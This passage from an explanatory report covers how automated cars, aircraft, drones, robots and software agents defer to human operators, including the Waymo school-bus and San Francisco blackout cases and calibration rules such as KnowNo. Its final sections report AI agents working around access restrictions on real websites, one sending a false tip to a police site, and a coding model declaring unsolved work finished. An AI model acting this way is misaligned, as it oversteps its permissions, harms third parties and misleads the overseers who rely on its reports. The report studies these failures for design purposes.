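Plotting which kinds of input the system defers also helps. Wundram and Baumgartner discovered the shortcut in their glaucoma study by tracking what share of diseased eyes each method deferred. Their curves also showed that some methods could not reach certain deferral rates, because a tiny change in the threshold made the system go from deferring some images to deferring all of them. A hospital with enough doctors to review only 20% of images could not use such a method safely.

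The novel curve will usually be based on few examples. With 50 novel test inputs, an observed error rate of 20% could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 34%. Designers should show that range on the plot and redraw both curves whenever the system, the operators or the mix of inputs changes.

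## Handing over to an operator: time, information and staffing

A good deferral rule can still fail at the handover. The question may reach the operator too late or with too little information about the scene to answer it, or every operator may be busy with other cars.

### How long people take

Most measurements of handover time come from driving simulators. A volunteer reads or uses a phone while the simulated car drives itself, until an alarm tells them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took control an average of 2.7 seconds after the alarm. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at a screen. They took less time if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment,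 but someone who meets a rare event will seldom have had that practice.

Drivers also took over sooner when the situation was urgent. In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with 5 seconds reacted faster but generally drove worse. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over when nothing was wrong, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Even after drivers have taken control, their steering can need 35 to 40 seconds to settle, as Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to manual*. A driver who takes the wheel within three seconds has therefore started to respond but may not yet understand the road. Designers also have to allow for slow drivers, because a time limit set at the average would be too short for many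 people.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, gives drivers ten seconds to take over from systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It first covered speeds only up to 60 km/h, and later up to 130 km/h. When the system needs the driver to take over, it sounds an alert and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it may not begin to do so until ten seconds after the alert started, unless a severe failure requires it to act at once.

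At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 m in ten seconds, then needs about another 160 m to stop at 4 m/s², the normal limit on braking in this manoeuvre. The system can give that much notice of a motorway exit on its map, but not of a mattress that comes into view 150 m ahead, about four seconds away. The regulation therefore requires the car to deal with imminent collisions by itself. Ten seconds is also too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study, but the regulation allows this because the car stops, rather than crashes, if the driver misses the deadline.

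The drafts of new UN regulations for fully automated driving rely more on a manufacturer's own safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the regulations in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of one of them, Regulation 185, to governments on 30 July. It will be adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the draft of a companion regulation sets no numerical performance requirements. Manufacturers will probably have to justify the handover times they choose, which suits a robotaxi with nobody at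 the wheel better than a fixed ten seconds would.

### Air France 447

A crew can have several minutes to take over and still fail. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed reading, the autopilot switched off. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, so two co-pilots had to take over, at night and in turbulence.

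France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the next four minutes in its 2012 final report. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The airspeed readings came back within about a minute. The captain returned after a minute and a half, but none of the three pilots recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

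The aircraft's signals made the problem harder to understand. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the sensor readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose and the warning started again. The co-pilots had not trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Automation handled nearly all flying at that height, so they had little practice flying manually there, an example of the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in 1983.

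The crew had a procedure for this fault. It begins by setting a known nose angle and engine thrust, which keep the aircraft flying safely whatever the speed display shows. But the procedure depended on two startled pilots remembering it. In principle, a computer could hold those settings while they worked out what had failed.

### When the system must reach a safe state first

A system can defer a decision directly only if

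wait for a free operator + transmission + understanding + action < time until the last safe moment.

A car travelling at 50 km/h will reach a strange arrangement of cones 60 m ahead in a little over four seconds, which is barely enough time for a remote operator to understand the situation. If the car stops first, the operator has minutes instead of seconds.

Driverless-car companies mostly work this way. Motional's cars stop before asking for help, and Ryan McNamara of Waymo told Senator Markey that remote assistance is not designed to help a car avoid collisions. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report based on the companies' letters, criticises them for one-way transmission delays that average from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has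 established a limit for remote advice. For a stopped car, transmission is the smallest part of the delay. Waymo's operators take seconds to reply, so halving a transmission delay of a quarter of a second would save very little.

The safe state also has to stay safe until the operator responds. Stopping in a traffic lane for a few seconds is often harmless, but a car that stays there for five minutes can block an ambulance. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar, argues that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, and that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should not count as having reached one.

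Most decisions in moving traffic, or in an aircraft that has lost its instruments, can therefore go to a person only after something else has stabilized the situation. Similarly, staff can refine the wave height in a tsunami warning only after the worst-case warning is out.

### The Austin school bus

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case in which time was not the problem. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, but a vehicle equipped with an automated driving system passed it.

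An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth driver passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

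The car had already acted correctly, and deferring to the agent led it to act wrongly. It is unclear how long the car would have waited if no answer had come. The NTSB has not published what the agent could see, and its account does not establish the cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months.

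This was one of a series. The Austin school district had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo told CBS News that none of the cases had led to a collision and that its cars do better around school buses than people do. Human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year, and five of the six vehicles that passed this bus had human drivers. But comparing safety would require knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus. NHTSA's investigation of the company's school-bus fix covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations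 since March.

### Asking a better question

The car's question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. An agent who answers "No" may mean that the vehicle is an ordinary bus, that its signals are off, or that the picture doesn't show any signals. The car should treat these three cases differently, but it receives the same answer for all three.

Separate questions would remove part of the ambiguity, and a "can't tell" button would remove more. The screen could also state the consequence of an answer, such as "If you answer no, the car will drive past." Christopher Nalevanko of Zoox wrote that the company's tool shows operators the car's planned action. Seeing this gives an operator a reason to check again before giving an answer that releases the car.

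A few seconds of video would show a flashing light better than a still picture, which may catch the light while it is dark. The agent also hasn't seen what led up to the request, since Waymo's agents watch no particular car and take requests from a common pool. An agent who sees only the end of the scene, with other drivers passing the bus, could easily conclude that the bus isn't loading. The request could also include the fact that the car has already stopped and the reason. But an agent who knows the software's assessment may simply agree with it, so for serious questions a designer might reveal that assessment only after the agent has answered.

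Companies tend to respond to a wrong answer by correcting the person who gave it. Waymo immediately decertifies an agent who makes a mistake and requires retraining, while May Mobility builds a simulation of the event and counsels the operator. Both measures are sensible, but neither fixes the question, which the next agent could misread in the same way. Waymo also measures its agents on both handling time and correctness. Measuring time is reasonable when a queue is growing, but it gives agents a reason to settle for their first impression.

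### Second opinions and rejected answers

A car that asks an agent a question should combine the answer with its own evidence. Suppose its software puts the chance that a school bus's signals are active at 90%, and agents get such questions wrong 5% of the time. A "no" is then 19 times as likely if the signals are off as if they are on (95% against 5%), so it cuts the odds that they are on from 9 to 1 to about 0.47 to 1, which is still a 32% chance. That is too high a risk to drive past the bus, but a car that relies on the answer alone would do so.

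A second "no" from an independent agent would cut the chance to about 2.4%. Whether that is low enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how harmful it would be to wait, as in the deferral rule. The car needs the second opinion only when the first answer would let it go. If the first agent says the signals are on, the car stays put and can ask again in half a minute, so checking adds little work. But two agents who see the same blurred picture and the same double question will tend to make the same mistake, so the second agent should get a fresh view or a differently worded question.

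All seven companies that Markey questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office replied that the Austin case casts doubt on this, because the car followed a wrong answer and broke the law.

The objection is sound against the companies' original claim, but weaker against the narrower claim that a car will not follow advice into an obstacle. In Austin the path was clear. The advice was wrong only on the question the car had flagged as uncertain, so a check for obstacles could not catch the error. A single case also cannot show how often cars successfully reject bad advice.

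A better rule would require more evidence for answers that permit a dangerous action than for answers that prevent one. The car should also discard an answer if the scene has changed since it requested help. But rejecting too many answers also causes problems. When Waymo cars stood still across San Francisco in December 2025, Smith speculated that they might have been rejecting operators' advice, though Waymo gave a different explanation.

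### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The table combines the accounts that Waymo and the city later gave to the California Public Utilities Commission with a text message quoted in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

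| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cope |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5 pm | The cars' requests for confirmation rise well above the usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking Grant Avenue, near a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
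| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine on Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time that day |

Waymo (2026) told the commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more from which, by the commission's definition, they could not proceed without help. But in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to collect the rest, at least 63, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Its summary of a later hearing refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers.

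The city's figures come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency-services hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it probably on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The emergency number received about 40% more calls than usual that day, so the dispatchers had little time to spare.

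The city believes its records undercount the problem because staff were dealing with the emergency instead of writing reports. It documented at least four cases in which emergency workers moved a car themselves, while Waymo knew of two. Neither side's figures show how much the cars worsened traffic that the blackout had already disrupted.

Before the blackout, Waymo's software was already designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes sent an operator a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the reply. These requests came in faster than operators could answer them. Philip Koopman told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure" and apparently not the cars' software, and that Waymo should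 have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

An earlier warning came on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the Waymo hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The company acted after the mayor sent a text message.

### How a queue turns into standing traffic

Requests for confirmation can quickly overwhelm operators. Suppose 1,000 cars each meet a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and ask for confirmation every time. They would send 500 requests a minute. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 operators can answer only 140 a minute.

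A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once the cars still moving send requests only as fast as the operators can answer them. If each moving car sends one request every two minutes, this happens when 280 cars are moving and sending 140 requests a minute. The other 720 are standing at junctions, 70 of them with an operator and 650 in the queue. Each answer takes about five minutes to arrive (720 / 140). Starting from free-flowing traffic, about 450 cars would be standing after two minutes and 660 after five.

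An operations manager who looked only at the number of answers per minute might miss the failure, because every operator is working at full speed and the effects appear in the streets.

The same rule works for a small fleet. With 250 cars, the operators would receive about 100 requests a minute and answer each one immediately. They could keep up with at most about 350 cars. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks during early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages, so the rule may have become unsafe because the fleet grew.

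The example is harsher than the real blackout. At 500 signals a minute, the example's fleet would cross 7,000 in 14 minutes, while Waymo's cars took all day. Either the real demand was concentrated in a short period, or the operators could answer far fewer than 140 questions a minute, or other requests from cars stuck in traffic took up their time. Waymo's 70 agents serve every city where it operates, and each is allowed to handle only the kinds of request they are certified for. The company has not published the number of requests or how long each took.

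### Asking less, sorting requests and sharing answers

Reducing the number of questions has an uneven effect.

| Share of dark signals at which a car asks | Requests per minute without delays | Cars standing | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 400 | 720 | 5 minutes |
| 50% | About 220 | 440 | 3 minutes |
| 25% | About 120 | About 60 | About 30 seconds |
| 10% | About 50 | About 25 | About 30 seconds |

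(The first figure is below 500 because a car is not driving while it waits for its answer.)

Halving the number of questions leaves 440 cars in the road, but halving it again leaves almost none. Operators can keep up once questions fall to about 30% of the original number. Doubling the staff to 140 or halving the time per answer would have the same effect as halving the questions once. To answer every question without a queue, the company would need at least 200 operators working without a pause, nearly three times as many as it has.

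Triage, or sorting requests by urgency, affects which cars are left standing but barely changes how many. If 1 request in 20 comes from a car in the way of an ambulance or a fire engine, the operators can answer those almost immediately with about 7 of their 140 answers a minute. The other cars wait slightly longer. Triage can also free more than one car at a time. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the car at the front of a jam should get its answer before the ones behind it. That requires software that considers the fleet as a whole rather than each car separately. Waymo told the March 2026 hearing that it had set up a triage system for operational problems.

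The system should also remove a request from the queue once an answer is no longer needed. Waymo says that in normal service its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies. If agents still had to open each of these, the queue would consist largely of resolved requests when agents had the least time.

Using one answer for many cars reduces operators' workload most. Suppose the dark signals are at 200 junctions, and an operator's confirmation that a signal is out applies to every car that arrives in the next ten minutes. Operators then answer only 20 questions a minute, one per junction every ten minutes, however many cars pass through.

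This works for facts that are the same for all the cars, such as whether the signal is dead. Each car must still judge for itself whether a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. Sharing answers also spreads mistakes, and at 500 crossings a minute, one wrong answer would mislead about 25 cars. With so few questions left, though, the company could easily have two operators check each one.

### From deferral back to a prepared response

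As its main remedy, Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there receive that information and send fewer requests. Waymo also receives an alert when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, so that it can act sooner.

The cars already had a response to a dark signal, but they deferred when they were not sure that it applied. A signal with no visible light may be dead, but a truck may also be hiding it, or the camera may have failed. If a car knows that the whole district has lost power, a dead signal is far more likely, so the car can treat the junction as a four-way stop without asking. Waymo's cars can now use this prepared response instead of deferring, and people make one judgement about a district instead of hundreds about single junctions.

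The prepared response then has to be right more often without an operator's help. A marked region may contain junctions that still have power, and a map of an outage can be out of date within minutes. In this blackout, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, where taking turns is the wrong behaviour. Waymo's November 2026 recall over manual traffic control shows that its cars could still misread such scenes almost a year later. A sensible design would keep asking operators about junctions where a person seems to be directing traffic, and operators could answer quickly because they would spend less time on signals that are simply dark.

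The remedy is also specific to blackouts. An earthquake could damage roads, start fires and knock out traffic lights, and operators would then receive requests from the cars about all three at once. Koopman asked what would have happened if thousands of robotaxis had stopped after an earthquake.

### Staffing for events that hit every car

On an ordinary day, a shared pool of operators is efficient because the cars' problems are mostly unrelated. If 3,000 cars each ask one question an hour, about 50 questions arrive in a typical minute and rarely more than 70. If each takes 30 seconds to answer, 35 operators would usually be enough. That is too few when a single cause makes many cars ask at once. If 1,000 cars in a blackout ask for help at every traffic signal, demand rises about tenfold within minutes, an increase that could not have been predicted from ordinary days, however much data had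 been collected.

A company should therefore ask how many requests its worst plausible event would produce, and how long stopped cars could wait for answers before they caused harm. Keeping enough operators on duty all year to handle that event would be very expensive, and their skills would fade. Calling in reserves is cheaper, but people at home when the power fails won't be at their desks five minutes later. The other option is to limit the number of cars. Nalevanko wrote that Zoox monitors how busy its operators are and, if necessary, will reduce the number of available robotaxis, add operators or transfer requests to another centre.

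Suspending a service takes time to have an effect. Most of San Francisco's problem reports came after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because the cars still had to get through dark junctions to park or return to a depot. A company would do better to suspend service before its queue is long, using a trigger set in advance, for example when requests have exceeded capacity for three minutes. It would also do better to have cars pull over at the nearest legal space instead of crossing the city.

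The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules, since the company had already identified improvements. Its fixes address the fault it described, but the city is concerned about the next event, which may be larger and may not involve traffic lights. A company also cannot test its coordination with a fire department by itself.

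Outsiders cannot check whether the staffing is adequate. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often operators intervene. Waymo argued that the number is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most questions themselves, and that publishing it would help competitors. The first argument is fair as far as driving skill goes, but calculating a queue requires the number of requests per car and the time per answer. At the March hearing Waymo also declined to give its ratio of operators to cars, although it had published the underlying figures two weeks earlier. They work out at one agent on duty for every 43 cars. A regulator could ask for the highest request rate in any ten minutes of the past year and the longest wait, which would reveal little about the technology.

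More operators would not help if the mobile network failed too. Smith points out that if the power cut had also taken down wireless communication, the cars would have had no remote assistance. Waymo says a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. In a city-wide emergency, hundreds of cars would have to do that at once, on streets that fire engines also need.

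## General-purpose AI models: answer, or stop and ask

A car that treats an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop is using a response that engineers prepared. Large language models, and vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, can often suggest a sensible action for a scene that nobody prepared for. They learned from an enormous range of human writing, so they have general knowledge, for example that a boat should keep away from divers and that a drone shouldn't land on a burning roof. Working out a new response is therefore a serious alternative to matching the scene to a prepared one or deferring to an operator. But the models often take seconds to reply, and they can give wrong answers confidently.

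### A fast alarm and a slow judgement

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, divided the job between a fast novelty detector and a slow language model. On their drone, software names the objects in the camera image, and a small language model converts the list into a string of numbers. The detector compares these with numbers stored from uneventful flights. It raises an alarm if the scene is further from its nearest stored scenes than 95% of normal scenes are from theirs. All this takes about 0.05 seconds.

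The alarm means only that the scene is unusual. A larger language model then reads the description and decides whether to carry on or switch to a preset fallback, such as landing somewhere else. On the drone, GPT-3.5 took about 3 seconds to reply and GPT-4 about 19, so the flight controller has to keep every fallback reachable until the model replies. It plans a path to each landing place and keeps the paths identical for as long as the model may need to reply. In practice, the drone slows down while it waits.

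In 500 simulated flights, the drone always reached the landing place the model chose. A planner that ignored the model's delay succeeded 23% of the time, and one that started planning only after the danger appeared succeeded 15% of the time. The simulation assumed that the model replied within 1.5 seconds, and the result doesn't show that the model's choice was right. In a separate test, GPT-4 read descriptions of unusual scenes an air taxi might meet and judged whether each called for a fallback. It was right 90% of the time, catching 89% of dangerous scenes and raising false alarms on 10% of harmless ones. A much smaller model was right 52% of the time.

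The method works best when the problem can be described in words. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) reports that the method performed poorly on raw measurements from a robotic crane, so the researchers translated joint speeds into phrases such as "very slow" and "fast". On simulated roads, the false-alarm rate of a version that compared pictures directly rose from 5% to 57% when its stored scenes came from other routes, because it reacted to unfamiliar scenery.

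### Preparing the answers a few minutes early

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) moved the slow reasoning to before the alarm. During normal flight, one model picks out roofs where the drone could land and another lists kinds of danger, such as high temperatures or people nearby. Each query takes about 4 to 16 seconds. When an alarm comes, the drone needs about 0.01 seconds to check a place against the list and 1.3 seconds to plan a path.

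The danger check was at least 90% accurate for boats, cars and a walking robot when it used the best text model for each. But the best model was different for each machine, and the one that did best for cars was only 66% accurate on the walking robot, so a designer would have to test models on the actual machine.

In effect, the language model writes a small scenario database for the next part of the flight. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) measured how much time stored judgements save a robot arm that must know which objects are dangerous together, such as a hot soldering iron and a power drill. A new judgement from Claude took about 2 seconds, while retrieving stored ones took less than 0.02 milliseconds. Once a new judgement is stored, the robot can reuse it just as quickly, even if it is wrong.

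### Boats and cars

Draft international rules for autonomous ships would require a vessel that leaves its operating limits to enter a preset fallback, notify its operator and let the operator take control at once. The operator can easily need more than 20 seconds to take over, which gives a model time to choose a cautious manoeuvre. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this for a small harbour boat. Software draws numbered paths over open water on the camera image, and a vision-language model picks one or tells the boat to hold its position.

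They tested it on 40 scenes showing a fire, a person overboard, a warning sign or the flag that means divers are below. The models described the scenes well, scoring 0.83 out of 1 when they answered in about 6 seconds and 0.87 when they took 30 seconds or more. Choosing a path was harder, and the best model picked one that most human raters found acceptable in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position and 50% for always steering to starboard. With 40 scenes, the model's true figure could be anywhere from 52% to 80%. Most of the poor descriptions were of scenes with small, faint cues, especially the divers' flag. In five runs at sea, every step from alarm to human takeover worked, though a person raised the alarm by hand and the model took about 30 seconds.

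Waymo uses a similar division inside its cars. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a fast component that combines camera, laser and radar data, and a slower vision-language model for rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the slower model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Separate software checks the path before the car follows it. Waymo (2026) still describes this design, but neither account reports how often the slower model changes what a car does. The closed freeway lanes of 2026 show that the design can still miss unusual situations.

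Current models are stronger than most of those in these tests, so the accuracy figures probably understate what a designer could achieve today. Reply speed still limits their use on moving machines. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) gave driving models a deadline for each reply in simulation. Without a deadline, one model, ORION, completed 97% of its routes. With a half-second deadline it never left the start, because it needed about a second per reply. Another model kept driving and collided. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured typical replies of 4 to 6 seconds from cloud models directing a humanoid robot, and recommends leaving emergency stops to simple onboard monitors.

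### KnowNo, a rule for when a robot should ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a rule for deciding when a robot needs a person to choose between possible actions. A language model proposes four actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "something else". The model then scores all five, and the scores add up to 1. The robot keeps every option that scores at or above a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot acts, but otherwise it asks a person.

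Engineers set the threshold using past tasks for which they know the correct action. Suppose they have 19 such tasks and want the robot to succeed at least 80% of the time. They record the score the model gave the correct action in each task. The four lowest scores are 0.05, 0.11, 0.18 and 0.24, and the threshold is the fourth lowest, 0.24. In general, with n past tasks and an acceptable failure rate e, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is (n + 1) × e rounded down. The robot then receives two instructions in a kitchen with a plastic bowl and a metal one.

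| Possible action | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Something else | 0.04 | 0.02 |

After the first instruction, two actions pass the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. After the second, only one action passes, so the robot goes ahead.

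The 80% comes from ranking the scores. If the new task comes from the same mixture as the 19 past ones, the score of its correct action is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The robot discards the correct action only if its score falls below the fourth-lowest past score, which happens in 4 of the 20 places. In the other 80% of cases, the correct action stays on the list, and either it is the only one left or the person picks it.

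Unlike Chow's rule, this argument doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate probabilities. A worse model gives a lower threshold, which leaves more actions on the list and makes the robot ask more often. For tasks with several steps, engineers use the lowest score the correct action received at any step. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 tasks, then lowered the threshold slightly so that they could be 99% confident it was not too high because of the particular tasks they had used.

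In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo produced correct plans in 87% of tasks, against a target of 85% and a rate of 62% without help. The robot asked for help in 67% of tasks, compared with 81% under a simpler rule with the same success rate. It completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out the chosen action, which KnowNo's guarantee assumes it can do. The guarantee also assumes that the text description of the scene is complete and that the person answers correctly.

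The same calibration method can make a weak model safe only by making it very cautious. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two small models whether a simulated car's planned path would cause a collision. Without calibration, the models flagged 4.6% and 39.1% of the paths that led to a collision. With calibration and a better score taken from inside the models, they flagged 89.6% and 88.4% of those paths, but also about half of the safe ones. Roughly three in four alarms were false, even though as many as one in six test paths led to a collision.

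### When the guarantee lapses

The argument about ranks fails when new tasks differ from the calibration tasks. Suppose the robot with the 0.24 threshold moves from the kitchen to a laboratory, where someone asks it to heat a sealed flask. The model gives 0.95 to heating the flask and 0.02 to the correct action, loosening the cap first. Only heating the flask passes the threshold, so the robot does it without asking. The calculation doesn't check whether the threshold came from a similar kind of task.

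*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a limit on how much a related guarantee can weaken. The permitted failure rate rises by about 2d − d², where d measures how far the new distribution of errors is from the old one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). With d = 0.1, a guarantee of 80% success falls to 61%. The limit is useful for gradual changes that engineers can measure, but nobody knows d for an unprecedented task, and assuming d = 1 leaves no useful guarantee.

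The guarantee also covers only the average over all tasks, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, so it can hold even if the robot fails every rare task. If 1 task in 100 is out of pattern, a robot could get all of those wrong and still easily meet an 80% target. A designer who cares about rare inputs therefore has to calibrate on them separately, which requires enough examples of them.

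Later methods extend the guarantee a little. *When Environments Shift* (2026) generates artificial examples of a changed environment and calibrates on those, and its guarantee held in simulated environments it had not seen. It needs a variable that describes the change, so it suits changes that a designer can name. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained the language model to leave fewer actions above the threshold, which reduced the number of questions it asked. They also report that the method stayed robust when a real robot faced tasks and surroundings different from those used for calibration. These results are encouraging, but a few successes in changed settings do not amount to a guarantee.

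### How often software agents ask

KnowNo suits a robot that chooses from a short list of actions. An AI agent working on a company's computers might edit any file, run any program or fill in a form on any website, so nobody can list its possible inputs. Instead of acting or asking right away, it can also look more closely by opening the file, reading the log or trying the change on a copy. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, argues that an agent should look again when the result is likely to change its decision.

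Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how the programming agent Claude Code and its users behave. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of their interruptions).

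These figures show that Claude asks more when the work is harder, but not that it asks at the right moments. Anthropic cautions that some of Claude's questions may be unnecessary. The users' corrections suggest that Claude also fails to ask when it should, since in many of those cases a person knew something it needed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports a starker example from 1,750 runs by four models on 50 programming tasks. One model submitted its work as finished in every run, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them, so a reviewer could not use the fact of submission to tell which work to distrust.

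An agent that asks for one missing fact can do better than one that hands over the decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four answers is right. The model has one fact and the expert has the other, so each can narrow the answer to two possibilities and is right half the time. A system that learns to defer can only choose which of them decides, so it is also right half the time. If the model asks the expert for the missing fact and combines it with its own, it is always right. Similarly, an agent that has to delete old customer records may need to ask only for the date before which the company no longer has to keep them.

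### Agents that worked around restrictions

In October 2026 Anthropic described a more serious failure in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune reports that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

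The account covers only cases in which something went wrong, so it can't show how often Claude stops correctly. It does show a weakness in any rule that makes an agent ask only when it is unsure. An agent can be certain how to get past a blocked page but have no permission to do it, and a confidence threshold would let it go ahead.

An agent can at least recognise a block easily. Like a symptom-based procedure at a nuclear plant, the rule "if access is refused, stop and report it" doesn't require the agent to know why access was refused. But the rule doesn't help when nothing blocks the agent, for example when a form accepts a false report.

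### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic wants Claude to be slow to conclude that a safeguard doesn't apply to the case at hand, and would much rather Claude report that it can't do a task than get round the safeguard. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement when the uncertainty is ordinary. Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. On long tasks it should avoid waiting idly, for instance by sending a person a question and continuing with other work, or by making choices that are easy to reverse. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

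OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document, similarly instructs its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. A designer makes the same comparison when setting a deferral rule, but the model estimates both during the task.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, relies less on such estimates. THE Journal reports that the draft puts human control ahead of finishing a task and requires a model to accept failure rather than work around the rules. A fixed order of priorities is easier to test than a judgement about consequences, but it leaves more work unfinished, because some restrictions will be mistakes that a sensible employee would quickly get someone to correct.

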